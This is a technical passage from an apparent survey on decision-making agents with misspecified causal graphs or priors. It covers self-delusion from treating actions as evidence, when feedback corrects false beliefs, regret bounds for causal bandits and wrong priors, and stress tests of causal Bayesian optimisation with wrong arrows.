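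The dieter's graph fails because it has no arrow between the supplement and health. Suppose she adds one from the supplement to health and leaves the chemical–health arrow reversed. She would then estimate health separately for each combination of supplement and chemical, and her prediction would be

Σ p(c | a) × p(h | a, c) = p(h | a) = 1/2, summed over the values of c,

with or without the supplement. She would stop taking it. She would still be wrong about the chemical, and might pay for a drug that lowered it directly, but the reversed arrow would no longer distort her decision about the supplement.

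Spiegler shows in the working paper that an agent whose graph is the true one plus extra arrows never has biased beliefs, because it learns from the data that those arrows have no strength. Adding arrows to a graph that is already wrong, however, can introduce bias. For example, a graph whose only arrow is X → Z is perfect, but if the agent adds Y → Z without linking X and Y, the graph is no longer perfect and average forecasts can become biased.

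The false effects can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues report a result of Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss about a researcher who studies whether salt shortens life. Longevity takes decades to observe, so the researcher measures blood pressure and fits the chain salt → blood pressure → longevity. Even if salt and longevity are uncorrelated, the chain can imply a correlation as high as 0.5. The implied correlation is the product of salt's and longevity's correlations with blood pressure. When salt and longevity are uncorrelated, the squares of those two correlations add up to at most 1, so their product is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both are about 0.71. With a longer chain of well-chosen intermediate variables, the implied correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

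### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The dieter correctly treats taking the supplement as an intervention, but her graph is wrong. An agent with an accurate model of its environment can also go wrong if it treats its own actions as observations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. An agent learns a model from records of the expert and then has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is.

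The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. Suppose it now updates on its choice as if the expert had made it. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so the agent becomes certain of finding the prize, though the true probability is still 1/2. If it had picked box 2, it would have become just as certain that the prize was there.

In the expert's records, the location of the prize (θ) influences the choice of box (a). The agent's own choice doesn't depend on θ, so the agent should update on do(a), which removes that arrow. If o is what the agent finds in the box, the two ways of updating are

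- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The rule for interventions is the Bayesian learning rule given at the start, in which no factor scores the agent's own actions. It leaves the probability at 1/2 until the agent has opened the box.

In this example, opening the box ends the delusion, but a delusion can last when outcomes are noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulate a five-armed bandit problem in which the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence therefore multiplies the odds that an arm is best, relative to any other arm, by six when it chooses that arm. If the arm gives no reward, those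 odds fall only by a factor of three. A failed choice raises the agent's probability that the arm is best from 1/5 to 1/3, whereas an agent that treats its choice as an intervention would lower it to 1/13.

Each agent played three runs of 20 rounds. The agent that treated its choices as evidence mostly played a wrong arm in two of its runs. The agent that treated them as interventions tried more arms early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three. Six short runs are only a demonstration, but the arithmetic supports the result. While the agent that treats its choices as evidence keeps playing a wrong arm, its odds on that arm over the best one typically grow by a factor of about 3.5 per round, so further failures don't correct the mistake.

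This agent in effect adds an extra arrow to its causal graph, from the identity of the best arm to its own choice. Extra arrows are harmless in Spiegler's framework because the agent estimates their strength from the data. Here the agent estimates the arrow's strength from the expert's records, where the identity of the best arm did influence the choice, and applies that estimate to its own choices, which it does not influence.

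The remedy of calculating with do(a) requires the agent to know the direction of causation. Suppose someone put the prize into whichever box the agent chose. After choosing, the agent would be right to feel certain that its box held the prize. The calculation with do(a) gives the same answer, but only if the agent's graph has an arrow from the choice to the prize. An agent with the wrong graph can apply the remedy correctly and still get the wrong answer.

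Many agents do not have this problem. Ortega and colleagues note that standard methods in control and reinforcement learning treat actions as settings outside the probability model, which has the same effect as using do(a). The error also disappears if the agent can see everything the expert saw, and it is small if the observations reveal what is hidden. It can occur in systems that learn to predict a whole sequence of actions and observations and then generate the actions themselves. Their example is a language model that treats its own earlier statements as evidence that they are true.

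People seem to avoid treating an intervention like an observation, at least in simple cases. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Hagmayer and Sloman with two causal graphs that fit passive data equally well. An action caused an intermediate variable in the first graph and was caused by it in the second. When participants observed the action, they made the same inferences about the variable under both graphs. When someone chose or forced the action, they thought the variable was more likely to be present under the first graph than the second, as the rule for interventions requires.

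### When feedback corrects a causal belief

Spiegler's agent never revises its graph, but the agent that Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study in *Unintended Consequences* can. It assigns probabilities to a finite set of causal models, and it acts by setting some variables and observing others. It values both an action's immediate payoff and what it expects to learn from the action. Bayesian updating fails if the agent observes something it considered impossible, because the observation rules out every model it believed in. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent fallback beliefs for such occasions. They call a combination of beliefs and action a steady state if the action is optimal given the beliefs and its results leave the beliefs unchanged.

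An imaginary tribe illustrates how a false belief can last forever. The tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it is convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. It expects a payoff of 9 if it performs the ritual and 0 if it doesn't, and it is certain of its model, so it sees nothing to learn from skipping a day. The sun rises after every ritual, as both the false model and the true one predict. Skipping the ritual once would refute the false model, but the tribe never skips it because the false model predicts a lower payoff.

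A wrong causal model can lead to a decision whose results expose the error. In a story about colonial India, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding them. The governor's model ignores breeding, so he expects the bounty to reduce the snake population from 1 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 2, and to raise his payoff from −2 to −1. Instead, the population rises to 2 and his payoff falls to −5. He cannot explain this with his model, so he abandons it and withdraws the bounty.

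The governor and the tribe are equally certain of their false models. The governor learns because his model wrongly predicts the results of the action it leads him to take, whereas the tribe's model is right about the action they take and so gives them nothing to correct. Whether experience corrects a false causal belief therefore depends on whether the belief leads the agent to take an action whose results it gets wrong.

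The governor's recovery also depends on Halpern and colleagues' generous assumption that he falls back on the true model when his own fails. They describe these fallback beliefs as the analyst's account of how the agent would react, and the agent need not hold them consciously. A real governor might instead have blamed the rise on a wet season and doubled the bounty.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if the environment has no randomness and the true model is among those the agent can fall back on. Each change of belief rules out at least one model, and there are finitely many. In the steady state, the agent may still hold a false model, as the tribe does.

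When outcomes are random, the agent may keep switching between actions forever, as some of Esponda and colleagues' agents do. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between left and right, each of which pays off half the time. The agent has two models. In one, right pays off with probability 3/4 and left with probability 1/2, and in the other these probabilities are swapped. If the agent keeps choosing right, it gets paid half the time, as the model favouring left predicts, so it switches to left. Left also pays off half the time, as the model favouring right predicts, so the agent switches back.

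The agent in this example never falls back on other beliefs, because both models allow either result on any one occasion, and only the long-run frequencies are incompatible with them. The dieter would keep her false graph for the same reason. Her records as a whole are strong evidence against it, but no single period is impossible under the fitted graph. So when outcomes are noisy, an agent with a false causal model may never get the kind of surprise that made the governor change his mind. Unlike the tribe, which lacks the observation that would refute its belief, the dieter regularly takes both actions and has all the data she needs to discover that the supplement is useless.

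Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its set of models is incomplete. It assigns each action some probability of producing a result that none of its models can explain, and assigns a value to discovering such a result. This can make an action worth trying even if it looks poor under the agent's models. But the incentive is strong only when the familiar options look bad, so a tribe satisfied with its ritual would have little reason to skip it for a day.

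## How much reward can a wrong model cost?

A causal agent uses its graph to learn about many actions from the outcome of one, and to decide which actions are worth trying. This greatly reduces exploration when the graph is correct. With a wrong graph, the reward it loses can range from zero to a fixed amount in every round for as long as the agent runs.

### What a correct graph saves

*Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and colleagues, 2019) simulates an email campaign inspired by data from the software company Adobe. The agent can choose which product an email advertises (three options), the email's purpose (four) and the time of day it goes out (three), or leave any of these alone. That makes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 interventions. The reward is a click on a link in the email.

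Only three variables affect clicks directly: whether the subject line is short, which of two templates the email uses, and the time of day. These have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Product and purpose affect clicks only by determining which pool of emails the company picks from at random, and so how likely each type of subject line and template is.

Standard Thompson sampling would estimate 80 click rates separately. The causal version estimates 12, one for each combination z of the direct causes, and works out the rest from

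expected reward of action a = Σ P(z | a) × E[Y | z], summed over the combinations z.

In each round, the agent

1. draws a click rate for each combination from its posterior,
2. averages the 12 draws for each intervention, weighting each combination by how often that intervention produces it,
3. takes the intervention with the highest average, and
4. observes which combination occurred and whether the recipient clicked, and updates its beliefs about that combination.

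A click on one email with a short subject line therefore raises the agent's estimate for every intervention that can produce the same combination.

Suppose there are N variables with k possible values each, and n of them affect the reward directly. The agent can set each variable or leave it alone, so it has up to (k + 1)ᴺ interventions. Lu and colleagues prove that the regret of causal Thompson sampling after T rounds, averaged over the prior, is at most of order √(kⁿT), ignoring logarithms. The usual bound for an agent that doesn't use a causal graph is of order √((k + 1)ᴺT). In the email problem, the causal bound is smaller by a factor of √(80/12), or about 2.6.

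In another of their simulations, with 256 interventions and 16 combinations, the same calculation gives a factor of 4. The causal algorithms had about a third of the standard algorithms' regret after a few hundred rounds. Lu and colleagues also prove that, in an environment where only one of N two-valued variables affects the reward, the regret of standard algorithms must grow almost as fast as √(3ᴺT), so ignoring the graph can lead to much more regret.

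The agent has to know which variables affect the reward directly and how often each intervention produces each combination of them. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, drop the second requirement. Their agent knows the graph, which must have no hidden common causes, and learns all the probabilities from data. In one of their examples, age affects both a patient's treatment and the outcome, as in the clinic described at the start, but here the agent sees the patient's age after it has acted. The recovery rate if everyone receives treatment 1 is

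Σ P(recovery | treatment 1, age) × P(age), summed over ages.

A patient on treatment 1 provides evidence about the first factor regardless of whether a doctor or the agent chose the treatment. Elahi and colleagues' regret bounds are weaker than Lu and colleagues' because they grow with the number of actions in the worst case. This growth is unavoidable because Elahi and colleagues' setting includes ordinary bandit problems, in which one action's outcomes give no information about the other actions.

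### The cost of a slightly wrong prior

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study an agent that is wrong only about how common different environments are. Each environment is drawn at random from a true prior, but the agent uses a different one. The study is motivated by cases like a news site that can make only a few recommendations to each new user before the user leaves. The researchers compare the agent's total reward over H rounds with that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. Any difference is in addition to the regret that Thompson sampling has even with the true prior.

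They measure the error in the prior by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E.

It is 0 if the priors agree and 1 if they have nothing in common. The bound is

loss ≤ 2H² × TV × B,

where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. The proof has four steps, shown here with H = 100, TV = 0.001 and B = 1:

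1. Each agent chooses by a single draw from its posterior, so after the same history their choices differ by no more than their posteriors do.
2. After some histories, the posteriors are much further apart than the priors were. But these histories are rare enough that the average distance is at most 2 × TV, or 0.002.
3. These distances add up over the rounds, so the TV between the agents' whole runs is at most 2H × TV, or 0.2. This means that one can pair up their runs so that at least 80% of the pairs are identical.
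4. In the other pairs, the difference in reward is at most BH, or 100. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.2 × 100 = 20, out of a possible 100.

The horizon H appears twice because a longer run gives the agents more chances to diverge and more reward to lose after they diverge. When TV is 0.005 or more, the bound is at least 100 and so gives no information.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can reach about H² × TV/2 for some pairs of priors, which is a quarter of the upper bound when B = 1. This requires many more actions than rounds and a TV far below 1/H. They also consider agents that draw n models per round and take the action that looks best in any of them. For these agents, both the upper bound and the worst case are n times as large.

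The bound also covers some errors in the graph. If one environment in a thousand contains an arrow that the agent rules out, and the agent's prior is otherwise correct, then TV is 0.001 and the agent loses at most 20 over 100 rounds on average. If every environment contains the arrow, TV is 1 and the bound is useless.

### How a loss can persist

An agent with a bad prior may never collect the data that would correct it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with safe and risky actions. A safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the agent knows this. A risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the two values are equally likely. But the agent's prior assigns a probability of only 1/T² to the value 3/4, where T is the number of rounds.

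Suppose there is one action of each kind and T = 1,000. The agent tries the risky action only if it draws the good value, which at first has a one-in-a-million chance per round, so the chance that it tries the action at all in 1,000 rounds is at most one in a thousand. The risky action is good in half of all environments, and there the agent loses 0.25 in practically every round. Averaged over all environments, it loses about 0.125 per round, or 125 in total. Increasing T doesn't reduce the loss per round, because the prior gets worse as T grows.

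Trying the risky action once would lose no reward on average, since 3/4 and 1/4 average to 1/2. The evidence would also correct the prior quickly. Each success triples the odds on the good value, and each failure divides them by three. If the action is good, about 25 tries would typically bring the odds from one in a million to even.

According to Cai and colleagues, this doesn't contradict the standard theorems that Thompson sampling's average regret shrinks to zero. Those theorems keep the environment and the prior fixed as T grows, whereas the example uses a worse prior for each longer horizon. With a fixed probability of one in a million, the agent would try the risky action after about a million rounds on average and could eventually learn.

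They also prove an upper bound for rewards between 0 and 1:

regret per round ≤ √(K ln K / 2T) + √(K × D / 2),

where K is the number of actions and D is the KL divergence of the agent's prior for an action from the true prior. The first term is the bound for an agent with the correct prior, and the second is the price of the wrong one. Suppose there are two actions, each of which is good with probability 0.5, but the agent's prior has 0.45. Then D is 0.005 nats, and total regret over 100 rounds is at most about 15. The TV bound is useless here, because TV is about 0.05. But D is infinite if the agent rules out something that happens even once in a thousand environments, and then only the TV bound helps.

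The bound also holds when none of the agent's models is true, if D is replaced by the total log-likelihood that the agent's predictions would lose over T outcomes of an action. If only the prior is wrong, this total never exceeds the divergence between the priors for any T, but it can keep growing if the agent is misspecified. The agent that became certain a fair coin had a 0.6 probability of heads lost 0.02 nats per observation. If an agent with two actions loses that much on each, the bound's second term reaches 1 after 50 rounds. The bound gives no information from then on, because no agent can lose more than 1 unit of reward per round.

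### When the truth has little probability

The results so far average over many environments. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) instead bounds the agent's regret in one fixed environment to which its prior gives probability p. Dividing the average regret by p gives a simple upper bound, which grows a hundredfold when p is a hundred times smaller. For two actions and two models, one of them true, Liu and Li improve the bound to order √(T/p) over T steps, which grows only tenfold for the same change in p. If p is close to 1, regret is at most of order √((1 − p)T).

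They also construct environments in which regret grows at these rates. In the one for small p, the first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ, but under the false model this probability is 1/2 − Δ. The second action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 under both models, so the agent learns nothing from taking it. When the agent draws the false model, it takes the second action, so it learns only on the rare occasions when it draws the true model. Liu and Li set Δ = 1/√(8pT), which makes the two models hard to tell apart.

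The proven lower bound on the loss is √(T/p)/238. With p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, it is only about 4, although an agent that always took the second action would lose about 354. These bounds are therefore more useful for seeing how the loss grows than for predicting its size.

The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability stays the same on average, whatever the agent does, provided the true model is among those the agent considers. The true model's probability therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, so unlucky observations rarely make a poor prior much worse.

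Non-Bayesian algorithms can have this problem too. Liu and Li find nearly the same worst-case dependence on p in EXP4, an algorithm that gives weights to several advisers. Here p is the starting weight of the best adviser.

The bounds hold under different conditions:

| Result | Size | Type | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, causal Thompson sampling | Regret of order √(kⁿT) | Upper | The agent knows the reward's direct causes and how each action affects them |
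| Simchowitz and colleagues | Loss of 2H² × TV × B | Upper | Only the prior is wrong |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, worst case | Loss of about H² × TV/2 | Lower | Specially chosen priors, far more actions than rounds |
| Cai and colleagues | Additional regret of √(K × D / 2) per round | Upper | Actions are independent and the environment is stable |
| Cai and colleagues, risky action | Constant regret per round | Lower | The prior gets worse as T grows |
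| Liu and Li | Regret of order √(T/p) | Upper and lower | Two actions and two models, one of them true; the lower bound needs T ≥ 1/p |

### When the graph excludes the best action

An agent can also lose reward indefinitely because its graph rules out the best action. Elahi and colleagues use a method by Lee and Bareinboim that uses a graph to list the interventions that could be best. In their example with age, treatment and outcome, the list has three options: give everyone treatment 0, give everyone treatment 1, or leave the choice to the doctors.

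Suppose the agent's graph lacks the arrow from age to treatment. The agent then believes that the doctors' choices don't depend on age. If that were true, letting the doctors choose would produce a random mixture of the two treatments, which can't do better than always giving the better one. The method therefore removes the option of letting the doctors choose.

Now suppose that half the patients are young, and that treatment 1 cures 70% of young patients and 50% of old ones, while treatment 0 does the reverse. The doctors know this and give each patient the better treatment, so 70% of their patients recover. Either treatment given to everyone cures 60%. After T patients, the agent's regret is

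(0.7 − 0.6) × T,

which is 500 recoveries for 5,000 patients and 5,000 recoveries for 50,000.

If an agent never takes the best action, its regret is at least the number of rounds multiplied by the gap in expected reward between that action and the best one left on its list. This holds however the agent learns from the remaining actions. In this example, the regret equals that lower bound because the two remaining actions are equally good.

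The agent correctly predicts a 60% recovery rate for both options, so nothing it observes contradicts its graph. Records from before it took over would show that treatment depended on age, but that dependence disappears from its data once it assigns every treatment itself. Unlike the agent with the risky action, it would not improve by running longer, because it gives the true graph a probability of exactly zero.

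A missing arrow can also prevent the agent from identifying the best action, even when that action is still on its list. In the email campaign, suppose that people are more likely to click on emails about one product, whatever the subject line and template, but the agent's graph has no arrow from product to clicks. If two products lead to the same mixture of subject lines and templates, causal Thompson sampling gives them the same estimate no matter how many clicks it sees. If their click rates differ by 0.1 and the agent chooses between them at random, it loses 0.05 per round on average.

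Some missing arrows don't reduce reward. If the doctors chose treatments without regard to the patients' needs, leaving the choice to them would be no better than a fixed treatment, so the agent would lose no reward by excluding that option. An extra arrow usually reduces reward less than a harmful missing one. If the agent wrongly includes one more direct cause with k values, Lu and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of √k, or about 1.4 for a variable with two values, and average regret still shrinks to zero.

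Whether an agent would do better without a graph depends partly on how long it runs. A graph-blind agent, which learns from the same data without a graph, would try all three options in the hospital. With a correct prior, the first term of Cai and colleagues' bound limits its average regret over 5,000 patients to about 91, far below the 500 lost with the wrong graph. The loss from the wrong graph exceeds the graph-blind agent's bound for the same number of patients after about 165 patients.

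With 256 interventions and the same gap of 0.1, that would take about 71,000 rounds. The graph-blind agent might do much better than its bound, so the wrong graph isn't necessarily better until then. But with many actions and little time, an agent may lose less by following a graph that excludes the best action than by trying every action.

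## What do simulations show when part of the causal model is wrong?

Regret bounds describe the worst case, so they don't measure how much a typical error worsens performance over a realistic number of trials. Researchers have studied this in causal Bayesian optimisation by giving an optimiser a graph with one wrong arrow while leaving the simulated environment unchanged. The wrong arrow often makes no difference, sometimes makes the result much worse, and occasionally improves it. The effect depends largely on whether the error changes which interventions the optimiser tries.

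### How causal Bayesian optimisation uses a graph

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of some variables when each trial is expensive. It maintains a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives every possible setting a predicted outcome and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near settings the optimiser has already tried and larger elsewhere. If lower outcomes are better, a common rule is to try the setting with the highest expected improvement:

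E[max(best outcome so far − outcome of this setting, 0)].

Suppose the model predicts that setting A will beat the best outcome so far by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that setting B will equal it, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so the optimiser tries B.

The causal version also uses a graph, and Huang and colleagues describe two uses for it before the first trial. The first is to narrow the list of candidate interventions. An optimiser that can set 20 variables has over a million combinations of variables to consider, and the graph can rule many of them out.

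Their simplest environment, ToyGraph, is the chain X → Z → Y with the equations

Z = e^(−X) and Y = cos Z − e^(−Z/20),

plus a little noise. The optimiser can set X, Z or both, and wants Y to be low. X affects Y only through Z, so the optimiser can ignore X and set Z directly. The best value of Z is about −3.2, which gives Y ≈ −2.17. Setting X can't do as well, because e^(−X) is never negative, and the lowest Y it can reach is about −1.86.

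The graph also supplies priors. If it implies that passive data can determine an intervention's effect, the method estimates the effect from those data and uses the estimate as the model's starting prediction. It also increases the prior's standard deviation where the estimate is uncertain.

A wrong graph can corrupt the list of interventions or the prior. It can remove the best intervention from the list, as it did for the hospital agent that never let the doctors choose, or it can produce a prior that is precise but wrong. Suppose the prior predicts that an intervention will be 1 unit worse than the best outcome so far. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the expected improvement is about 0.08, and the optimiser may still try the intervention once the alternatives look poor. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the expected improvement falls to about one hundred-millionth, and the optimiser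 will practically never try it.

If the optimiser does try an intervention, it uses the real outcome to correct its model of that intervention. In the original form of causal Bayesian optimisation, each candidate intervention has its own model, which is updated directly from its outcomes. Causal Thompson sampling in the email campaign instead had to calculate every estimate using the graph.

### One wrong arrow at a time

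Huang and colleagues stress-tested six methods in eight simulated environments. The methods were the original, CBO, and five later ones (cCBO, DCBO, MCBO, HCBO and CoCaBO). Four of the environments were artificial, and the others were based on coral reefs, protein signalling, a prostate cancer marker and HIV treatment. In each environment, the researchers added, deleted or reversed one arrow in the graph given to the method, but the outcomes always came from the true environment.

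They ran each combination with 20 random seeds, for budgets of 20, 50 and 100 trials, and scored the results in two ways. A score called GAP rates the best intervention found and how soon the method found it. The other, PA-GAP, rewards progress throughout the run. This gives 6 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 288 comparisons with the correct graph for each type of error:

| Error in the graph | Score got worse | Score improved | No change |
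|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow added | 150 (52%) | 78 (27%) | 60 (21%) |
| Arrow deleted | 153 (53%) | 76 (26%) | 59 (20%) |
| Arrow reversed | 156 (54%) | 75 (26%) | 57 (20%) |

CBO's scores worsened most often, 34 to 37 out of 48 for each type of error. HCBO's scores improved nearly as often as they worsened. The ranking of the methods also changed with the error. With an added arrow and 100 trials, no method had the best GAP score in more than three environments, and plain Bayesian optimisation, which uses no graph, was best in one.

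When a wrong graph improves the score, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the limited number of trials and don't regard it as evidence that the wrong graph is better. A wrong graph can weaken an overconfident prior, change the list of candidates, or happen to send the search in a good direction early on.

They also warn that the runs with wrong graphs were separate from the runs with correct ones. Even plain Bayesian optimisation, which never uses a graph, scored slightly differently in the two sets. They therefore describe the percentages as coarse indicators of sensitivity.

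The comparisons are not independent either, because the two metrics score the same runs and each method appears several times in each environment. If all 288 were independent, 150 worse scores against 78 better ones would be very strong evidence of harm. If there were effectively only 48 independent comparisons, one for each method in each environment, the same proportions would give 25 worse and 13 better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

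Other scores in the survey suggest that the separate runs affected the counts. A further test, on omitted variables, includes CBO's scores with full information in three of the same environments. At least 17 of these 18 scores match its scores with an added arrow to three decimal places. Deleting an arrow also left 17 of the 18 unchanged. But if at least 34 of CBO's 48 scores got worse, at most 14 can have stayed the same or improved. So at least three of the identical scores must have been counted as worse, because the count compared them with correct-graph scores from different runs.

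MCBO's scores suggest the same thing. After 100 trials, its GAP score with the correct graph was 0.652 in one of the artificial environments, 0.878 in the protein environment and 0.510 in the prostate cancer environment. With a wrong arrow, these scores each fell by 30%, to 0.456, 0.615 and 0.357, whichever type of error the graph contained. The individual arrows are unlikely to have caused such a uniform drop, and a difference between the two sets of runs seems more likely. The stress test is therefore weak evidence about how often a wrong arrow does harm.

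### Leaving out a common cause

In the omitted-variable test, Huang and colleagues removed a common cause from both the method's graph and its data. They compared CBO and CoCaBO with and without that variable in three environments, again with 20 seeds. Of the 36 scores, 18 were higher with the variable hidden and 18 were lower.

Whether hiding a variable helped or hurt depended on the method and the environment. CBO always did better in the prostate cancer environment when it could not see patients' body mass index, and always did worse in an artificial environment called Chain-hard. CoCaBO always did worse in the HIV environment. Most of the differences are small compared with their standard errors. If the runs are treated as independent, only one difference is more than twice its standard error. In that case, CBO's GAP score in the HIV environment with 50 trials improved from 0.355 to 0.590.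 Among 36 comparisons, one or two differences of this size would be unsurprising even if hiding the variable had no effect.

The equations of Chain-hard show how a hidden common cause can mislead an agent without making its decision worse. They are

Z = −0.5X + noise and Y = −W − 3ZX + noise,

where X, W and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent can set W and Z to values between −1 and 1, and wants Y to be low on average. The hidden variable is X, which affects both Z and Y.

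Setting Z has no effect on X, which still averages zero. The term −3ZX then averages zero too, so every value of Z is equally good. In passive data, however, X averages −0.4z when Z = z, so −3ZX averages 1.2z². An agent that can't see X and interprets this pattern as the effect of Z will believe that moving Z away from zero raises Y, so it will choose Z = 0 and W = 1. It expects Y to average −1, which it does, and no other intervention does better.

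The agent's belief about Z is false, but the action based on it is one of the best available. In the clinic described at the start, by contrast, a hidden common cause made the worse treatment look better. If CBO's estimates are accurate, its lower scores in Chain-hard can't be due to a false belief about which intervention is best, so they must come from how the search went or from chance.

### Errors that leave decisions unchanged

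Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *AgentCBO*. Their optimiser builds its graph with help from a language model, but their theory applies to any causal optimiser that uses a graph only to list candidate interventions and set priors. They call two graphs "routing-equivalent" if both produce the same candidates and priors. They prove that, given the same data and random draws, an optimiser makes the same next choice with either graph. For example, a false arrow into a variable that has no effect on the outcome does no harm if it changes neither the candidates nor the priors.

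They also bound the effect of small changes to the priors. Suppose two graphs give the same candidates, but the predicted improvements differ by at most a and the standard deviations by at most b. If every trial costs at least 1 unit, the expected improvement per unit of cost differs by at most

a + b/√(2π) ≈ a + 0.4b

for any intervention. If a and b are both 0.05, this is about 0.07. The intervention that looks best with one graph is then within 0.14 of the best score with the other. This covers a single choice. Over a whole run, one different choice leads to different data, which may lead to further different choices.

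An optimiser with the right list of candidates can still have wrong priors. Wei and colleagues compared 376 pairs of graphs from six environments, where the two graphs in each pair differed by a deliberate edit. The edit left the list of candidates unchanged in 323 pairs. In 141 of those (44%), however, it changed the prior prediction for some intervention by more than 0.05, and the largest change was about 2 units of the outcome.

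To see whether such errors affect results, they deleted one arrow from the correct graph in each of ten environments. They chose an arrow on a path from a variable that the optimiser could set to the outcome. Each altered graph had its own control, with the same 20 seeds and the correct graph, so this study avoids the problem of separate runs. Deleting the arrow made the result significantly worse in five environments, after a correction for making ten comparisons. Lower outcomes are better, and each environment has its own units:

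| Environment | Average best outcome with the correct graph | With one arrow deleted | Runs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | −90.97 | −44.78 | 20 of 20 |
| Ackley | −7.50 | −6.05 | 20 of 20 |
| PISHCATGraph | 0.21 | 0.39 | 20 of 20 |
| CCBOHealth | 5.11 | 5.45 | 17 of 20 |
| CompleteGraph | −2.50 | −1.33 | 15 of 20 |

In all five, the deletion changed the list of candidates. In Rosenbrock, for instance, the optimiser has two variables to set and always keeps the option of setting either one alone, but the deletion removed the option of setting both together.

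The other five environments showed no significant harm. The list of candidates changed in two of them. In the other three, it stayed the same and the results changed only slightly. This pattern fits the theory, but deleting an arrow can change the priors as well as the candidates, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the candidate list. It also doesn't estimate how often a random error is harmful, because Wei and colleagues chose arrows that could carry an intervention's effect to the outcome.

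Losing candidates can also help. In CompleteGraph, the optimiser can set three variables, B, D and E, and two hidden variables also affect the outcome. E directly affects the outcome, so the correct graph includes it. Yet CBO with the known graph reached −2.48 on average in 50 steps, while two versions of AgentCBO, which build their own graphs, reached a better (lower) score of −3.57.

To investigate why, Wei and colleagues gave the optimiser the correct graph but restricted it to three candidates. When these were B alone, D alone and the two together, the optimiser found an outcome of −3 or lower in 14 of 20 runs. When E replaced B or D, it never did. They also traced one successful run of AgentCBO, in which a revised graph cut the list from seven candidates to four by dropping the combinations that included E. When they repeated that run with the correct graph and the shortened list, the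 result was −3.28, compared with −2.07 for the full list.

This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation of why a wrong graph can improve a score. With only 50 steps, the optimiser gained more from concentrating on a good pair of variables than it lost by ignoring some combinations. But the benefit depended on which candidates remained, and deleting a single arrow in the same environment made the average result worse by more than 1 unit.

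### Do extra arrows cost less than missing ones?

Extra arrows should harm performance less than missing ones, at least in the long run, because data can correct an extra arrow but not a missing one. A reversed arrow combines both errors, since it omits a real effect and adds a false one.

A linear model makes the difference concrete. Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models*, study an agent that wants to bring the averages of several variables to chosen targets. It does this by adding a constant to each variable while leaving the arrows intact. They give the example of reprogramming cells by changing the activity of certain genes. Their agent knows the graph and learns the strengths of its arrows. If B is the table of those strengths and μ is the list of target averages, the best constants to add are

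a = μ − Bμ.

In words, each variable needs its target value minus whatever its direct causes will already contribute.

Suppose X causes Z with strength 1, and each variable has noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An agent whose graph has no arrow between them assumes that X contributes nothing to Z. An agent with the arrow reversed does the same, but it also believes that Z affects X. If it fits its graph to passive data, it estimates this false effect at 0.5, because the two variables are correlated. The averages that each agent achieves are these:

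| Agent's graph | Target: X = 2, Z = 2 | Target: X = 0, Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | X = 2, Z = 2 | X = 0, Z = 2 |
| Arrow missing | X = 2, Z = 4 | X = 0, Z = 2 |
| Arrow reversed | X = 1, Z = 3 | X = −1, Z = 1 |

Zhang and colleagues measure error by squared distance from the target. For the first target, the missing arrow leads to an error of 4 and the reversed arrow to an error of 2. For the second, the missing arrow causes no error, because X should be zero and so contributes nothing to Z, while the reversed arrow still leads to an error of 2. If X and Z were unrelated, an agent that wrongly assumed X → Z would eventually hit both targets.

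How long that takes can matter a good deal. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, also study linear models in which the agent knows the graph but not the strengths. Their agent chooses which variables to intervene on in each round, and an intervention changes the strengths of the arrows into a variable. With N variables and T rounds, they prove that regret is at most of order

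d^(L + 1/2) × √(NT),

ignoring logarithms, where d is the largest number of direct causes that any variable has and L is the length of the longest path in the graph.

Many extra arrows would change neither d nor L, but one that raises d from 2 to 3 in a graph with L = 2 increases the bound by a factor of about 2.8. The agent would then need nearly eight times as many rounds for the same guarantee on its average regret. With L = 4, the bound grows by a factor of about 6. The actual loss may be much smaller, since these are upper bounds.

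To prove that some regret is unavoidable, Varıcı and colleagues construct two environments that differ in only one arrow but have very different expected rewards, because the arrow's effect compounds as it passes through the layers of the graph. An agent whose graph omitted such an arrow could badly misjudge its options.

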